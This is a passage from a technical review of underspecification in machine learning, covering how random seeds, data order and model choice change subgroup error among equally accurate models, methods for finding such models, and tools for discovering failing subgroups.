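The same researchers studied a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it 10 times on images from the United States and India, changing only the random initial weights at that stage, and tested the resulting models on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one.

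The models' AUC varied more on images from the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was likely because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. D'Amour and colleagues compared the two standard deviations, allowing for the uncertainty in each, and obtained a z-value of 2.47 (one-sided p = 0.007). Sample size alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although 10 models are few for estimating a spread. The researchers also compared two of the models in detail. Both models' predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well for the four familiar cameras, but the match differed markedly between the models for the new camera.

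The formula ε/p does not apply exactly to AUC, because the overall AUC is not a weighted average of the AUCs for each camera. It also includes comparisons between a diseased eye from one camera and a healthy eye from another. The overall AUC can still hide differences between cameras, but finding the largest possible difference requires a separate calculation.

Differences between runs were much larger in Camelyon17, the collection of tumour images from several hospitals. *WILDS* (2020), which set up the standard benchmark on these images, reports consistent accuracy across 10 seeds on images from the training hospitals. At the test hospital, the standard deviation across the same seeds was 6.4 points. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed across runs, about a third of runs would fall more than 6.4 points from the mean.

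*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a still wider range for a larger mix of models on the same task. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from hospitals in the training data, accuracy at the unseen hospital ran from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The high variability remained when the researchers averaged each type of model over 10 training runs, so seeds account for only part of the range and architecture must matter too. They suggest that variability may be high partly because images from the same slide or hospital are similar. Such images provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated images would, and the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph tissue.

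A small number of labelled images from the new hospital would reveal most of these differences. In some experiments on Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test hospital's images, fewer than 1,000. Their models' accuracy on this sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on the rest.

### Data order and under-represented groups

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) varied the initial weights and the data order separately to find out which source of randomness matters more for subgroups. For their main task, they trained a small neural network to predict from census records whether each of 195,665 people in California earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared its errors for women and men.

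Their measure of the gap, called average odds, is the mean size of two differences between women and men. One is the difference in the true positive rate, the share of high earners whom the model identifies. The other is the difference in the false positive rate, the share of lower earners whom it labels as high earners. A value of zero means that both rates are the same for women and men.

The researchers trained 50 networks with both the initial weights and the data order changing, 50 with only the initial weights changing, and 50 with only the data order changing. Average odds varied far more between runs than the F1 score, a measure of overall performance. Most of that variation disappeared when every run used the same data order, but fixing the initial weights hardly reduced it.

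They also tracked the gap through 200 passes over the training data, after overall accuracy had settled. When runs used the same data order, their gaps rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation of 0.94. When runs used the same initial weights but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. The same pattern appeared in two other datasets, one on employment and one on smiling faces. Heavy dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, weakened the pattern but did not remove it, with correlations of 0.80 for the same order and 0.13 for different orders.

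The gap moves so much because the network's predictions keep changing for the smallest group in the training data, women with high incomes. The share of these women whose prediction changed at least once after accuracy had settled was almost twice that of any other group. Because the group is so small, these changes have little effect on overall accuracy. Longer training did not stabilize the gap, which was still fluctuating after 3,000 passes.

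The most recent training examples had the strongest influence. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved versions of the network from different runs and trained them all for one more pass on the same data in the same order. The gaps between women and men, which had varied widely across the versions, became similar. In another experiment, they ended a pass with batches containing a chosen mix of high-earning and lower-earning women. Equal numbers of each reduced average odds about as much as established methods for correcting bias. One high earner for every three lower earners made the gap worse than in ordinary training but preserved overall accuracy. Someone could therefore change how a model treats a group without adding or removing records, and a check of overall accuracy would not reveal it.

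Initial weights may still matter in other models. The main networks had one hidden layer of 64 units, and for the face images they received features from a larger, fixed network. The experiments therefore could not show how random initial weights affect the features that a deep network learns from images. In Camelyon17, by contrast, those learned features accounted for most of the variation between runs.

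### Road crashes in three London boroughs

How much the seed matters can depend heavily on the architecture. In *Replication Failure and Trivial Baselines in Road-Level Crash Prediction*, Patel (2026) rebuilt a published model that predicts which roads will have crashes and compared it with a modified design. Both are graph neural networks, which pass information between connected road segments. The score is the share of each day's crashes that fall on the 20% of road segments with the highest predicted risk, so a random ranking scores about 20%.

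Across five seeds, the published architecture's scores spread over 18.2, 20.8 and 35.7 points in the three boroughs, while those of Patel's modified design spread over about 4 points. Comparing the two designs on a single run could therefore overstate or understate the difference between them. In Lambeth, the modified design led by 18.5 points with one seed but by 9.6 on average over five. In Westminster, it led by 8.0 points with one seed and 13.6 on average.

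The wide spreads are weaker evidence of underspecification than they appear, because Patel scored the boroughs separately without holding overall accuracy fixed, and some runs failed to train. One run in Westminster scored 42.6%, which an ordinary held-out test would have exposed. The seed also does not control all the randomness. Three training runs with the same seed and data scored 75.5%, 83.2% and 84.5% on one test period, because the graphics processor does not always add numbers in the same order, so rounding errors differ. A test period in another borough gave identical results each time.

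Patel also ranked road segments by their number of past crashes, which involves no training or random seed, so the results do not vary from run to run. With about eight years of records, this ranking was the most accurate method, averaging 83.9%, compared with 80.1% for the modified network and 66.6% for the published architecture.

### Fine-tuned speech and language models

There is still little evidence on large language models, partly because repeated training is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to study cognitive biases in fine-tuned models, notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for this reason. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on standard collections of language tasks. On one task, the variance in accuracy was 18.22, or a standard deviation of about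 4.3 points. These scores are for whole tasks, so they show that overall performance can be unstable, but not whether equally accurate runs treat subgroups differently.

The most direct evidence comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, which connects an audio encoder to a language model with about two billion parameters. They trained it with six seeds on 460 hours of clear English speech from the LibriSpeech collection. Every run started from the same weights, but the seed could affect the data order and dropout. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of mistakes in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken.

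On held-out LibriSpeech recordings, the six runs differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on LibriSpeech did worst. The researchers then used Fair-Speech, whose recordings are labeled with the speaker's ethnicity, age, gender and other characteristics. Black and African American speakers had the highest error rate, and their error rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual 95% confidence interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

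The researchers compared the seed's effect with that of a deliberate design change, how much the model compresses audio before passing it to the language model. They trained nine models, one for each combination of three seeds and three compression levels. They measured the gap between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups as a proportion of the overall error rate. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3%. For gender and age, compression accounted for most of the variation, at 87.5% and 90.8% respectively.

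Some of the apparent variation between groups came from runs that were worse for everyone. Performance on LibriSpeech was nearly constant, but overall error on the other two collections varied between runs. A rise in overall error can widen a gap between groups. After Ginjala and colleagues adjusted for overall error, 81% of the seed variance in the ethnicity gap remained, compared with only 4% for accents, where the effect had originally looked largest. The ethnicity result is much better evidence that the runs differed in their error for particular groups, rather than just in their overall error.

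The seed had a much smaller effect with 960 hours of more varied training data. It caused more variation than compression did in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23 at 460 hours. Each comparison used one fairness measure and one way of dividing the speakers. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the seed's effect grew between 100 and 460 hours. Training for three passes over the 460 hours instead of one did not reduce the seed's effect.

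In a version with a language model about four times as large, the error rate across three seeds also varied much less on familiar recordings (0.06 points on LibriSpeech) than on unfamiliar ones (2.66 points on Common Voice). Both models belong to the same family and are much smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026, so these figures may not apply to those systems.

### Averages that reverse the ranking of models

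An average can also mislead when models differ in accuracy. Researchers often find that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also do better on data from a new source. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for large parts of the new data where the opposite is true.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether a patient had any of a set of conditions. They then tested the models on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection. Across the models, accuracy on the first four collections had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the fifth. But on a subset of 55,000 X-rays from the fifth collection (77%), the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the first four collections tended to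 be less accurate on this subset.

Both correlations can hold because overall error is an average weighted by subgroup size. If one model's error rate is 1 point higher than another's on 77% of the images, it can still have the lower overall error if its error rate on the remaining 23% is about 3.4 points lower. A model can therefore have the better average because of its accuracy on the minority, even though the other model is more accurate for most patients.

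The researchers found the subset with a search procedure that gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to make the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data as low as possible for a subset of a chosen size. Because this search could pick out accidental patterns, they tested each subset on models that weren't used to select it. The correlation was still negative, though weaker when the models used for selection and testing had entirely different architectures. In random subsets, the correlation stayed positive. It was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong, so the selected images were not just the difficult ones.

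The effect varied widely between datasets. In wildlife camera photographs, the overall correlation was 0.89, but a subset with about 16% of the images had a correlation of −0.77. That subset included partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the excluded images looked more like the training images, with animals in the centre of the frame in daylight. In PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons were tested on sketches, the largest clearly negative subset contained only 6% of the images. The researchers also tested vision-language models without training them on these tasks. These models showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 even on the selected subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness, because the models' training data may have included the public datasets, or may have differed equally from both kinds of image.

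MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. The correlation of −0.60 is a tendency across 1,800 models, with many exceptions. The models differ in architecture, earlier training and settings, so the correlation does not measure variation between runs of one pipeline. Salaudeen and colleagues also attribute the pattern to a different cause, features that raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it elsewhere. Some of these failures may therefore be structural, in which case choosing among equally accurate runs would not remove them.

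## Obtaining equally accurate models to compare

A single trained model has only one error rate in each subgroup, which isn't enough to calculate variance across runs. Resampling the test data doesn't help, because it only shows how that model's error rate would change with different test cases. In the speech experiment by Ginjala and colleagues, one group's error rate varied much more between seeds than the confidence interval for a single run suggested. An auditor therefore needs more models, and each way of obtaining them produces models from a different part of the equally accurate set.

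### Retraining with new seeds and settings

The most direct method is to rerun the training pipeline. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al.) retrains models several times, changing a small part of the pipeline each time, usually the random seed. It confirms that the models have nearly equal held-out performance, then compares them on stress tests. If the developer would also have chosen a seed at random, these runs are a fair sample of the models that could have been deployed. The spread in their results measures run-to-run variance directly, while most other methods only approximate it.

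In 2023, Ganesh and colleagues estimated that training one model about as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost $450,000. Training fifty such models would have cost more than $22 million.

If one run in ten has a high error in some subgroup, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all miss it, and a 12% chance that 20 runs will. More runs reduce this risk, but they can't reveal models that the optimiser never reaches. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained ignored 49 features that each allowed perfect accuracy, and more seeds would probably have given the same result. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call variation across seeds a "conservative indicator". Systematic differences between equally accurate runs show that a pipeline is underspecified, but it may still be underspecified if the runs agree.

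Changing the architecture or the training settings produces models that changing only the seed may not. In the kidney experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained three types of recurrent network with five seeds each. Differences between the types are relevant to a particular pipeline if its developer would have accepted any of the three, because the choice between them was then as arbitrary as the seed. If the developer had good reason to use only one type, those differences aren't part of the pipeline's run-to-run variance. Training several seeds of each type lets an auditor examine the variation between types separately from the variation between seeds.

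### Listing every near-optimal decision tree

For some small model classes, a computer can find the whole set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) does this for decision trees with few leaves, using an algorithm called TreeFARMS. In a decision tree, the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about a case lead to a leaf, which gives the prediction. With only 10 yes-or-no features and at most four levels of questions, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, far too many to check one by one.

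TreeFARMS gives each tree a score equal to its training error plus a penalty λ for every leaf. It finds the lowest score, then keeps every tree whose score is at most a chosen percentage higher. Suppose the best tree has five leaves and misclassifies 25% of the training data, and λ is 0.01. Its score is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, and a tolerance of 5% sets the limit at 0.315. The algorithm then reaches an unfinished tree with four leaves, and the leaves that are final already misclassify 28% of the data. Even if the rest of the tree made no mistakes, its score would be at least 0.28 + 0.04 = 0.32, so the algorithm can discard it and every larger tree that keeps those final leaves.

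The limit becomes tighter when some cases have identical features but different labels, because every tree must get some of those cases wrong. To save memory, TreeFARMS also groups subtrees with the same score instead of storing each complete tree. On the COMPAS reoffending data, with λ at 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, the set contained about 10¹² trees. For sets too large to fit in memory, Xin and colleagues provide a way to sample trees uniformly at random. In their tests, random forests and a Bayesian tree method, both of which generate many trees, did not sample the set effectively.

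With a complete list, an auditor could calculate every tree's error in a subgroup and find the exact minimum and maximum. But the list is complete only for this type of tree and this score. With λ at 0.005, a tree with four fewer leaves can have a training error 2 percentage points higher and still receive the same score. An auditor who wants equally accurate trees would also need to check their held-out error.

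### Searching for the model that disagrees most

Marx and colleagues search for extreme members of the set instead of listing them all. They start with the linear classifier that has the lowest training error, then look for another that agrees with it on as few people as possible while making at most ε more errors. They write this search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One variable per person is 1 if the two classifiers agree about that person and 0 if they don't. A solver can prove that no linear classifier within the tolerance disagrees with the first on more people than the one it found. If it runs out of time, it still gives upper and lower limits on the largest possible disagreement.

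One way to find out whose predictions depend on the choice of model is to fit a separate classifier for each person in the data, making it as accurate as possible while requiring it to reverse the original model's prediction for that person. If the classifier's error is within the tolerance, an equally good model would have changed that person's outcome. This method requires solving one optimisation problem per person.

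The baseline's error rate R limits how often any competitor can disagree with it. With only two possible labels, one classifier must be wrong whenever two disagree, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most 2R + ε. The four classifiers in the earlier table each have an error of 25%, and any two of them disagree on 50% of the points, which is the maximum when the tolerance ε is zero. With a baseline error of 2% and a tolerance of 1 percentage point, no competitor could disagree with the baseline on more than 5% of cases.

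Marx and colleagues note that a sample of models may understate the disagreement, because it won't contain every competitor. Their search avoids this problem for linear classifiers, and they say it can easily accommodate other performance measures and constraints. An auditor could presumably use it to find the highest error that the tolerance permits in a chosen subgroup. But the search may find a classifier that ordinary training would never produce, so its result is a worst case and can't be used to estimate how often that case would occur.

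### Training models to rely on different features

Exact searches of this kind are not practical for large neural networks. Teney and colleagues instead train several networks together and penalise them for being similar. The penalty uses each network's input gradient, which records how much its prediction would change after a tiny change in each part of the input. For two networks with gradients g₁ and g₂ on the same training example, the penalty is

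cos²(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂)² / (|g₁|² |g₂|²).

It is 1 when the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case small random changes to the input affect the two predictions independently.

This penalty is too easy to satisfy on its own, because each network can become sensitive to a different isolated pixel while all of them make the same predictions on real pictures. Teney and colleagues therefore use unlabelled images to learn which kinds of variation occur naturally, and add a second penalty when a network's gradient points outside that natural variation. Training minimises the sum of the ordinary prediction loss and the two penalties.

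The researchers then remove both penalties and train each network further on masked images. Each pixel remains visible only to the network that was most sensitive to it, and the other networks receive a random value from another image in its place. This keeps the networks different while making them more accurate. For the four-tile images, the table shows the best model's accuracy when only the named tile predicts the label.

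| Training | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence penalty only, 1,024 models | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| Both penalties, 8 models | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| Both penalties and masked training, 8 models | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained directly on the test condition | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

Eight models trained with both penalties did far better on house numbers than 1,024 models trained with the independence penalty alone, and slightly worse on clothing and vehicles. Most of the improvement on clothing came from the masked training. Finally, the researchers trained new networks on the pixels that pairs of the best models had relied on. Average accuracy across the four conditions then reached 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for networks trained directly on those conditions.

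In the Camelyon17 experiment described earlier, the independence penalty alone raised the best model's accuracy at the test hospital from 68.4% to 74.6%, and also restricting the gradients to natural variation raised it to 81.6%. In another experiment, three models answered yes-or-no questions about photographs. Standard training reached at most 66.5% accuracy on one unfamiliar set of questions, and the full method reached 72.5%. The models often gave the same answer while focusing on different parts of the picture.

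Memory use grows in proportion to the number of models, but training time grows more slowly because the models share each batch of data. The method can also find only a limited number of useful models. The tile images varied naturally in about 24 independent directions, and the method no longer worked well with more than 24 models.

The procedure does not guarantee that the resulting models are equally accurate. Teney and colleagues observed that some models kept a high prediction loss while others trained normally. They suggest that the number of models that train successfully could indicate how underspecified a task is, but they leave testing this to later work. The method finds models that ordinary training overlooks, so their spread can't be used to estimate run-to-run variance.

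### Perturbing one trained model

Methods that need less computation make small changes to an existing model. *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles* (2019) looks for directions in which the weights can move without changing the training loss much. It finds them using the Hessian, the matrix of the loss function's second derivatives, because the loss has low curvature in these directions.

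The example with two nearly identical features has one such direction. Starting from the weights (0.53, 0.47), raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the average squared error by about 0.004, while raising both by 0.1 adds about 0.04. The opposing change affects predictions only when the features differ. The local-ensembles method gives each test case a score approximately proportional to how much the model's prediction for that case varies under weight changes that barely affect the error. A high score means that the training data do not determine the prediction for that case.

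The method's developers found that these scores were related to the variation among 20 networks trained from different seeds, though less closely on a noisy diabetes dataset. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) explains that the method explores only the flat region around one solution, and that it is difficult to decide how many directions to count as flat. The method would probably miss much of the variation in Camelyon17, where networks trained from different seeds learned different internal features.

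Another way to alter a trained network is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of it. Each random choice gives a slightly different model, and those that remain accurate enough belong to the equally accurate set. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) reports that this method was 20 to 5,000 times faster than the alternatives it tested and gave better estimates of disagreement. All the altered models come from one set of trained weights, so agreement among them is weak evidence that separately trained models would agree.

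### Using checkpoints from a single run

Ganesh and colleagues propose saving checkpoints during a single training run and treating them as substitutes for models from separate runs. This is based on their finding that the gap between women and men depended mostly on the order of the latest training data. Each pass through the data uses a new random order, so the model at the end of each pass resembles the final model of another run.

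They compared the gaps at the end of 200 separate runs with those at passes 100 to 300 of one run, after overall accuracy had settled. The two cumulative distributions never differed by more than 0.07, and a statistical test found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.712). That test normally assumes independent observations, and checkpoints from the same run may not be independent, so the close match between the distributions is more informative than the p-value. Getting 50 checkpoints from one run takes about one-fiftieth of the computation of 50 separate runs.

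The shortcut works only if data order is the main source of variation, as it was in these small networks. All the checkpoints share the same initial weights, so comparing them can't reveal differences that arise early in training and persist. If a pipeline reduces its step size towards the end of training, late checkpoints may also be more alike than models from separate runs.

### When retraining a large model is impossible

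Few auditors can repeat the pretraining of a large language model, but those who have its weights can fine-tune it several times, changing the seed, the data order or the initial values of any new layers. This measures the variation that arises in fine-tuning but misses any that would arise from repeating pretraining, because every copy starts from the same pretrained weights.

The seed used in the first stage of training can affect a model's results. D'Amour and colleagues compared five BERT models that differed only in this seed. They used StereoSet, a benchmark that measures whether a language model prefers sensible sentences and whether it favours stereotypes. The models' overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, which differed in size, architecture and training data. Researchers can sometimes avoid running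 the first stage themselves by using models that others have released. Ganesh and colleagues mention a collection of 25 BERT models that Sellam and colleagues trained from scratch with different seeds.

Changing the prompt takes much less compute than training another model, but when the prompt is part of the input x, rewording it only evaluates the same function f at another point. If the answer changes when it shouldn't, the model has failed a contrastive test, but the result doesn't show what another training run would have learned. Asking the same question repeatedly also leaves the model unchanged, even if the answers vary because the system chooses its words partly at random.

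The distinction is less sharp when a developer writes one instruction and combines it with every input. Each wording of the instruction then creates a different predictor from the same weights. If two wordings have equal held-out performance but different subgroup errors, the developer's choice between them is underspecified. The variance across wordings could still be large when the variance across training runs is small, or the reverse.

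### Setting the tolerance and checking membership

Whatever method produces the models, an auditor must check that they are close enough in accuracy to count as equal. Marx and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on the uncertainty in measured performance, using confidence intervals or theoretical limits on how far training and deployment error can differ. Suppose two models are tested on the same 10,000 cases, and in 5% of them one model is right and the other wrong. The difference between their error rates then has a 95% margin of error of about 0.44 percentage points. A tolerance of 0.5 points would keep a model in the comparison when the test can't reliably show that it is worse.

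Researchers should set the tolerance before looking at the subgroups, because doubling it doubles the subgroup difference allowed by ε/p. Marx and colleagues rely less on a single value by calculating and plotting disagreement at every tolerance.

The performance measure also matters. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that the amount of disagreement changed considerably depending on whether the competing models had near-best loss, AUC or calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies). D'Amour and colleagues also check whether models with slightly better held-out scores do consistently better on the stress test. If they do, the tolerance may be too generous, and the small differences in accuracy could explain the result.

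Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, shows how a comparison can fail this check. Adu Bonsu set out to compare a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with logistic regression for predicting in-hospital deaths among intensive-care patients. The models were trained on 39,046 admissions, and the tolerance was set at 0.02 below the best AUC among five candidates. The table shows the models' results on 50,640 validation cases.

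| Model | AUC | Distance from the best | Within 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.8021 | 0 | Yes |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.7905 | 0.0116 | Yes |
| Small neural network | 0.7622 | 0.0399 | No |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.7538 | 0.0483 | No |
| Logistic regression | 0.7533 | 0.0488 | No |

Logistic regression fell short of the best model by more than twice the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.05 would have included all five models, but Adu Bonsu kept the original value after seeing the result. The original plan was to treat the subgroup gap between the two models as a lower bound on the largest gap among equally accurate models. That bound holds only if both models are within the tolerance, so Adu Bonsu withdrew the claim and presented the gap as a disagreement between two particular models.

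Comparing a model with a less accurate one can't demonstrate underspecification, because ordinary validation already distinguishes them. Subgroup differences would also be almost inevitable. If one model's overall error rate is 5 points higher than another's, its error must be at least 5 points higher in at least one subgroup, since the overall difference is a weighted average of the subgroup differences. Overall AUC isn't an exact average of subgroup AUCs, but a model that ranks patients worse overall will usually rank them worse in some subgroups too. Of the five candidates, only the random forest and the gradient-boosted trees had similar enough overall performance for a difference between them within a subgroup to count as evidence of underspecification.

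## Finding the subgroups where error concentrates

After training models to compare, an auditor must decide which subgroups to compare them in. Many audits measure the error in subgroups chosen in advance, such as age bands, sexes and ethnic groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) traces many of the best-known findings of algorithmic bias to this kind of analysis. One such finding is that commercial gender classifiers made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on other groups.

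With a fixed list, the auditor knows how many comparisons there will be before seeing any results. But the list reveals only the failures that someone thought to look for, and only if the data record the relevant property. Language models can now help when the property isn't recorded. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that uses a language model to label every example against a criterion the auditor writes in ordinary words, though the auditor still has to think of the criterion.

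### Hidden stratification

In medical imaging, a single label often covers several kinds of case. "Lung cancer", for instance, includes solid and subsolid tumours in different parts of the lung, and test data seldom record the tumour's type or location. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call the presence of such unrecognised subsets "hidden stratification". They found relative performance differences of about 20% on clinically important subsets.

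One of their examples is a network that finds hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Its AUC was 0.994, and it detected 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by type, and the detection rate was 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up only 6% of the total, so they hardly affected the overall detection rate, but they are presumably the ones doctors are most likely to miss.

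Another model detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a large public collection of chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Including patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated therefore raised the overall AUC considerably.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found these subsets in different ways. For the hip fractures, they labelled the test data using a fuller list of subtypes, but this method misses any subtype that isn't on the list. They found the chest drains by looking for patterns in the model's mistakes. This takes less labelling, though a person may overlook a rare subgroup. They also tried a simple clustering algorithm, which helped to separate subsets with good and poor performance. Clustering works only if the important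 subset is distinct in the features that the algorithm uses, and a person still has to interpret the clusters.

### Searching through a table

Automatic search is easiest with tabular data, because each column already describes the cases in terms a person can understand. The *WeakSpot* test in PiML, a Python toolbox for checking models, searches one or two columns chosen by the auditor. It either cuts each column's range into 10 bins of equal width or fits a small decision tree that predicts the model's errors from those columns. The tree splits the data where the error changes, and it is at most three levels deep, so it produces at most eight regions. The test then measures performance in each region. By default, it ignores regions with fewer than 20 cases and flags any other region whose accuracy is below the overall accuracy divided by 1.1.

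The toolbox's example is a model that predicts credit default in Taiwan with an accuracy of about 82%, which puts the threshold at about 75%. With a minimum of 100 cases per region, a search on one column of repayment history found one weak region, and adding a second column raised the number to five, one of which contained 191 test cases.

The default settings can hide problems. They run the test on the training data, where a model may make fewer mistakes than on new cases. The threshold is also lenient for very accurate models. If overall accuracy is 99%, the accuracy threshold is 90%, so a region with 9% error would not be flagged even though its error is nine times the average.

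A subgroup defined by three or more properties is beyond the reach of this test. Checking every combination takes far more work, since 30 yes-or-no properties can be combined in more than a billion ways. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, made such a search practical. If a subgroup has a share p of the data and error R_g, and the overall error is R, its score is

α(R_g/R − 1) − (1 − α)(1/p − 1).

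The first part raises the score for a high error rate, and the second lowers it for a small size. The weight α has to be above 0.5, because at 0.5 a subgroup would need more mistakes than the model makes in total to score above zero, which is impossible. Suppose a model makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 cases. One subgroup has 400 cases and 40% error, and another has 2,000 cases and 25% error. With α at 0.95, the smaller subgroup scores 1.65 and the larger one 1.23. With α at 0.8, the scores are −2.4 and 0.4, so the order reverses. The ranking of subgroups therefore depends on how the auditor weighs error rate against size.

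The search begins with single properties, then tries pairs, then larger combinations. For images with recorded attributes, *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses* gives the example of combining "male" with "more than 90% hidden from view".

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) explains that once the search rules out a subgroup, it can also rule out every narrower subgroup within it. A combination can't have more members or more mistakes than any of the subgroups it combines. By default, SliceLine requires a subgroup to have at least 32 cases or 1% of the data, whichever is larger, so if only 90 of 10,000 cases come from one hospital, the search can skip every combination that includes that hospital. It also calculates the highest score that any narrower subgroup could reach, and skips those subgroups if that score is too low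 for the final list.

These rules let SliceLine find the subgroups with the highest scores without checking every combination. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes an earlier tool, Slice Finder, which stops when it has found enough problematic subgroups and can miss worse ones. In *Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates*, Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm later adapted SliceLine's exact search to datasets that developers keep changing.

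### Searching through images and text

Images and text often have no columns to search, so most methods use embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents its inputs, to look for groups of similar inputs with many mistakes. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods. GEORGE reduces the embeddings to two dimensions and clusters the examples within each class. Spotlight looks for dense regions where the loss is high. Domino uses embeddings from CLIP, which represents pictures and captions in the same space. Domino groups images that look alike and that the model being tested gets wrong in similar ways, then finds a text description that fits each group.

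A description from a separate model such as CLIP may not match the reason for the mistakes. Konforti and colleagues therefore use concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as a bird's size, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Their method, CB-SLICE, takes the images the model misclassified and changes each predicted concept in turn to see which most affect the predicted class. It then clusters the images by the model's confidence in those concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both true and predicted concepts. Finally, it describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which images belong to it.

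On a task of adding two handwritten digits, CB-SLICE found a fault that the researchers had not planted. In one cluster, the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6.

The four datasets used to test the methods have known failing groups, such as land birds photographed over water. The table shows results for concept bottleneck models that learned the concepts before the classes. The first number is the share of a discovered group's 10 most typical examples that belong to the known failing group, and the number in brackets is the share for the whole discovered group.

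| Dataset | Spotlight | GEORGE | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 5% (4%) | 22% (13%) | 72% (17%) | 78% (70%) |
| Celebrity faces | 0% (9%) | 49% (17%) | 63% (45%) | 92% (66%) |
| Cats and dogs | 20% (10%) | 83% (69%) | 70% (51%) | 82% (76%) |
| Sums of digits | 5% (1%) | 17% (9%) | 44% (20%) | 95% (90%) |

CB-SLICE did best on nearly every measure, but it also used more information, namely the true concept labels, which in the bird data include the background that defines the failing groups. It may do worse when the available concepts do not describe the cause of a failure. To study an ordinary network, an auditor would also have to train a concept bottleneck model, whose mistakes might differ from the network's.

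The benchmark doesn't penalise false discoveries either. It matches each known failing group with the most similar group that a method found, so any number of meaningless extra groups would leave the score unchanged. CB-SLICE clusters only the images that the model got wrong, so to calculate an error rate, the auditor has to apply a cluster's description to all the images, including those the model got right. The model classified about 80% of land birds over water correctly, so a watery background alone did not make it fail.

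For object detection, *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks each proposed description before accepting it. A vision-language model rates from 0 to 1 how well an object fits a description such as "bicycle at night". If the description captures a real weakness, error should rise with the rating. This requirement is sensible, but the main version of the test accepts a description if error rises steeply enough in any one of many small windows of data, which can happen by chance. An alternative version also requires a statistically significant correlation.

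Zhang and colleagues' benchmark can't be used to measure how often such chance findings occur, because they replaced every mistaken prediction outside the known failing groups with the correct answer. This removed the scattered mistakes that a search could combine into a false pattern.

### How searching exaggerates error

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% in every subgroup, and an auditor checks 200 separate subgroups of 100 cases each. By chance, the worst subgroup will typically contain about 19 mistakes. If the auditor reports only that subgroup, it will appear to have almost twice the average error rate, even though its true rate is the same as the others'. In 100 new cases from that subgroup, the expected number of mistakes is 10.

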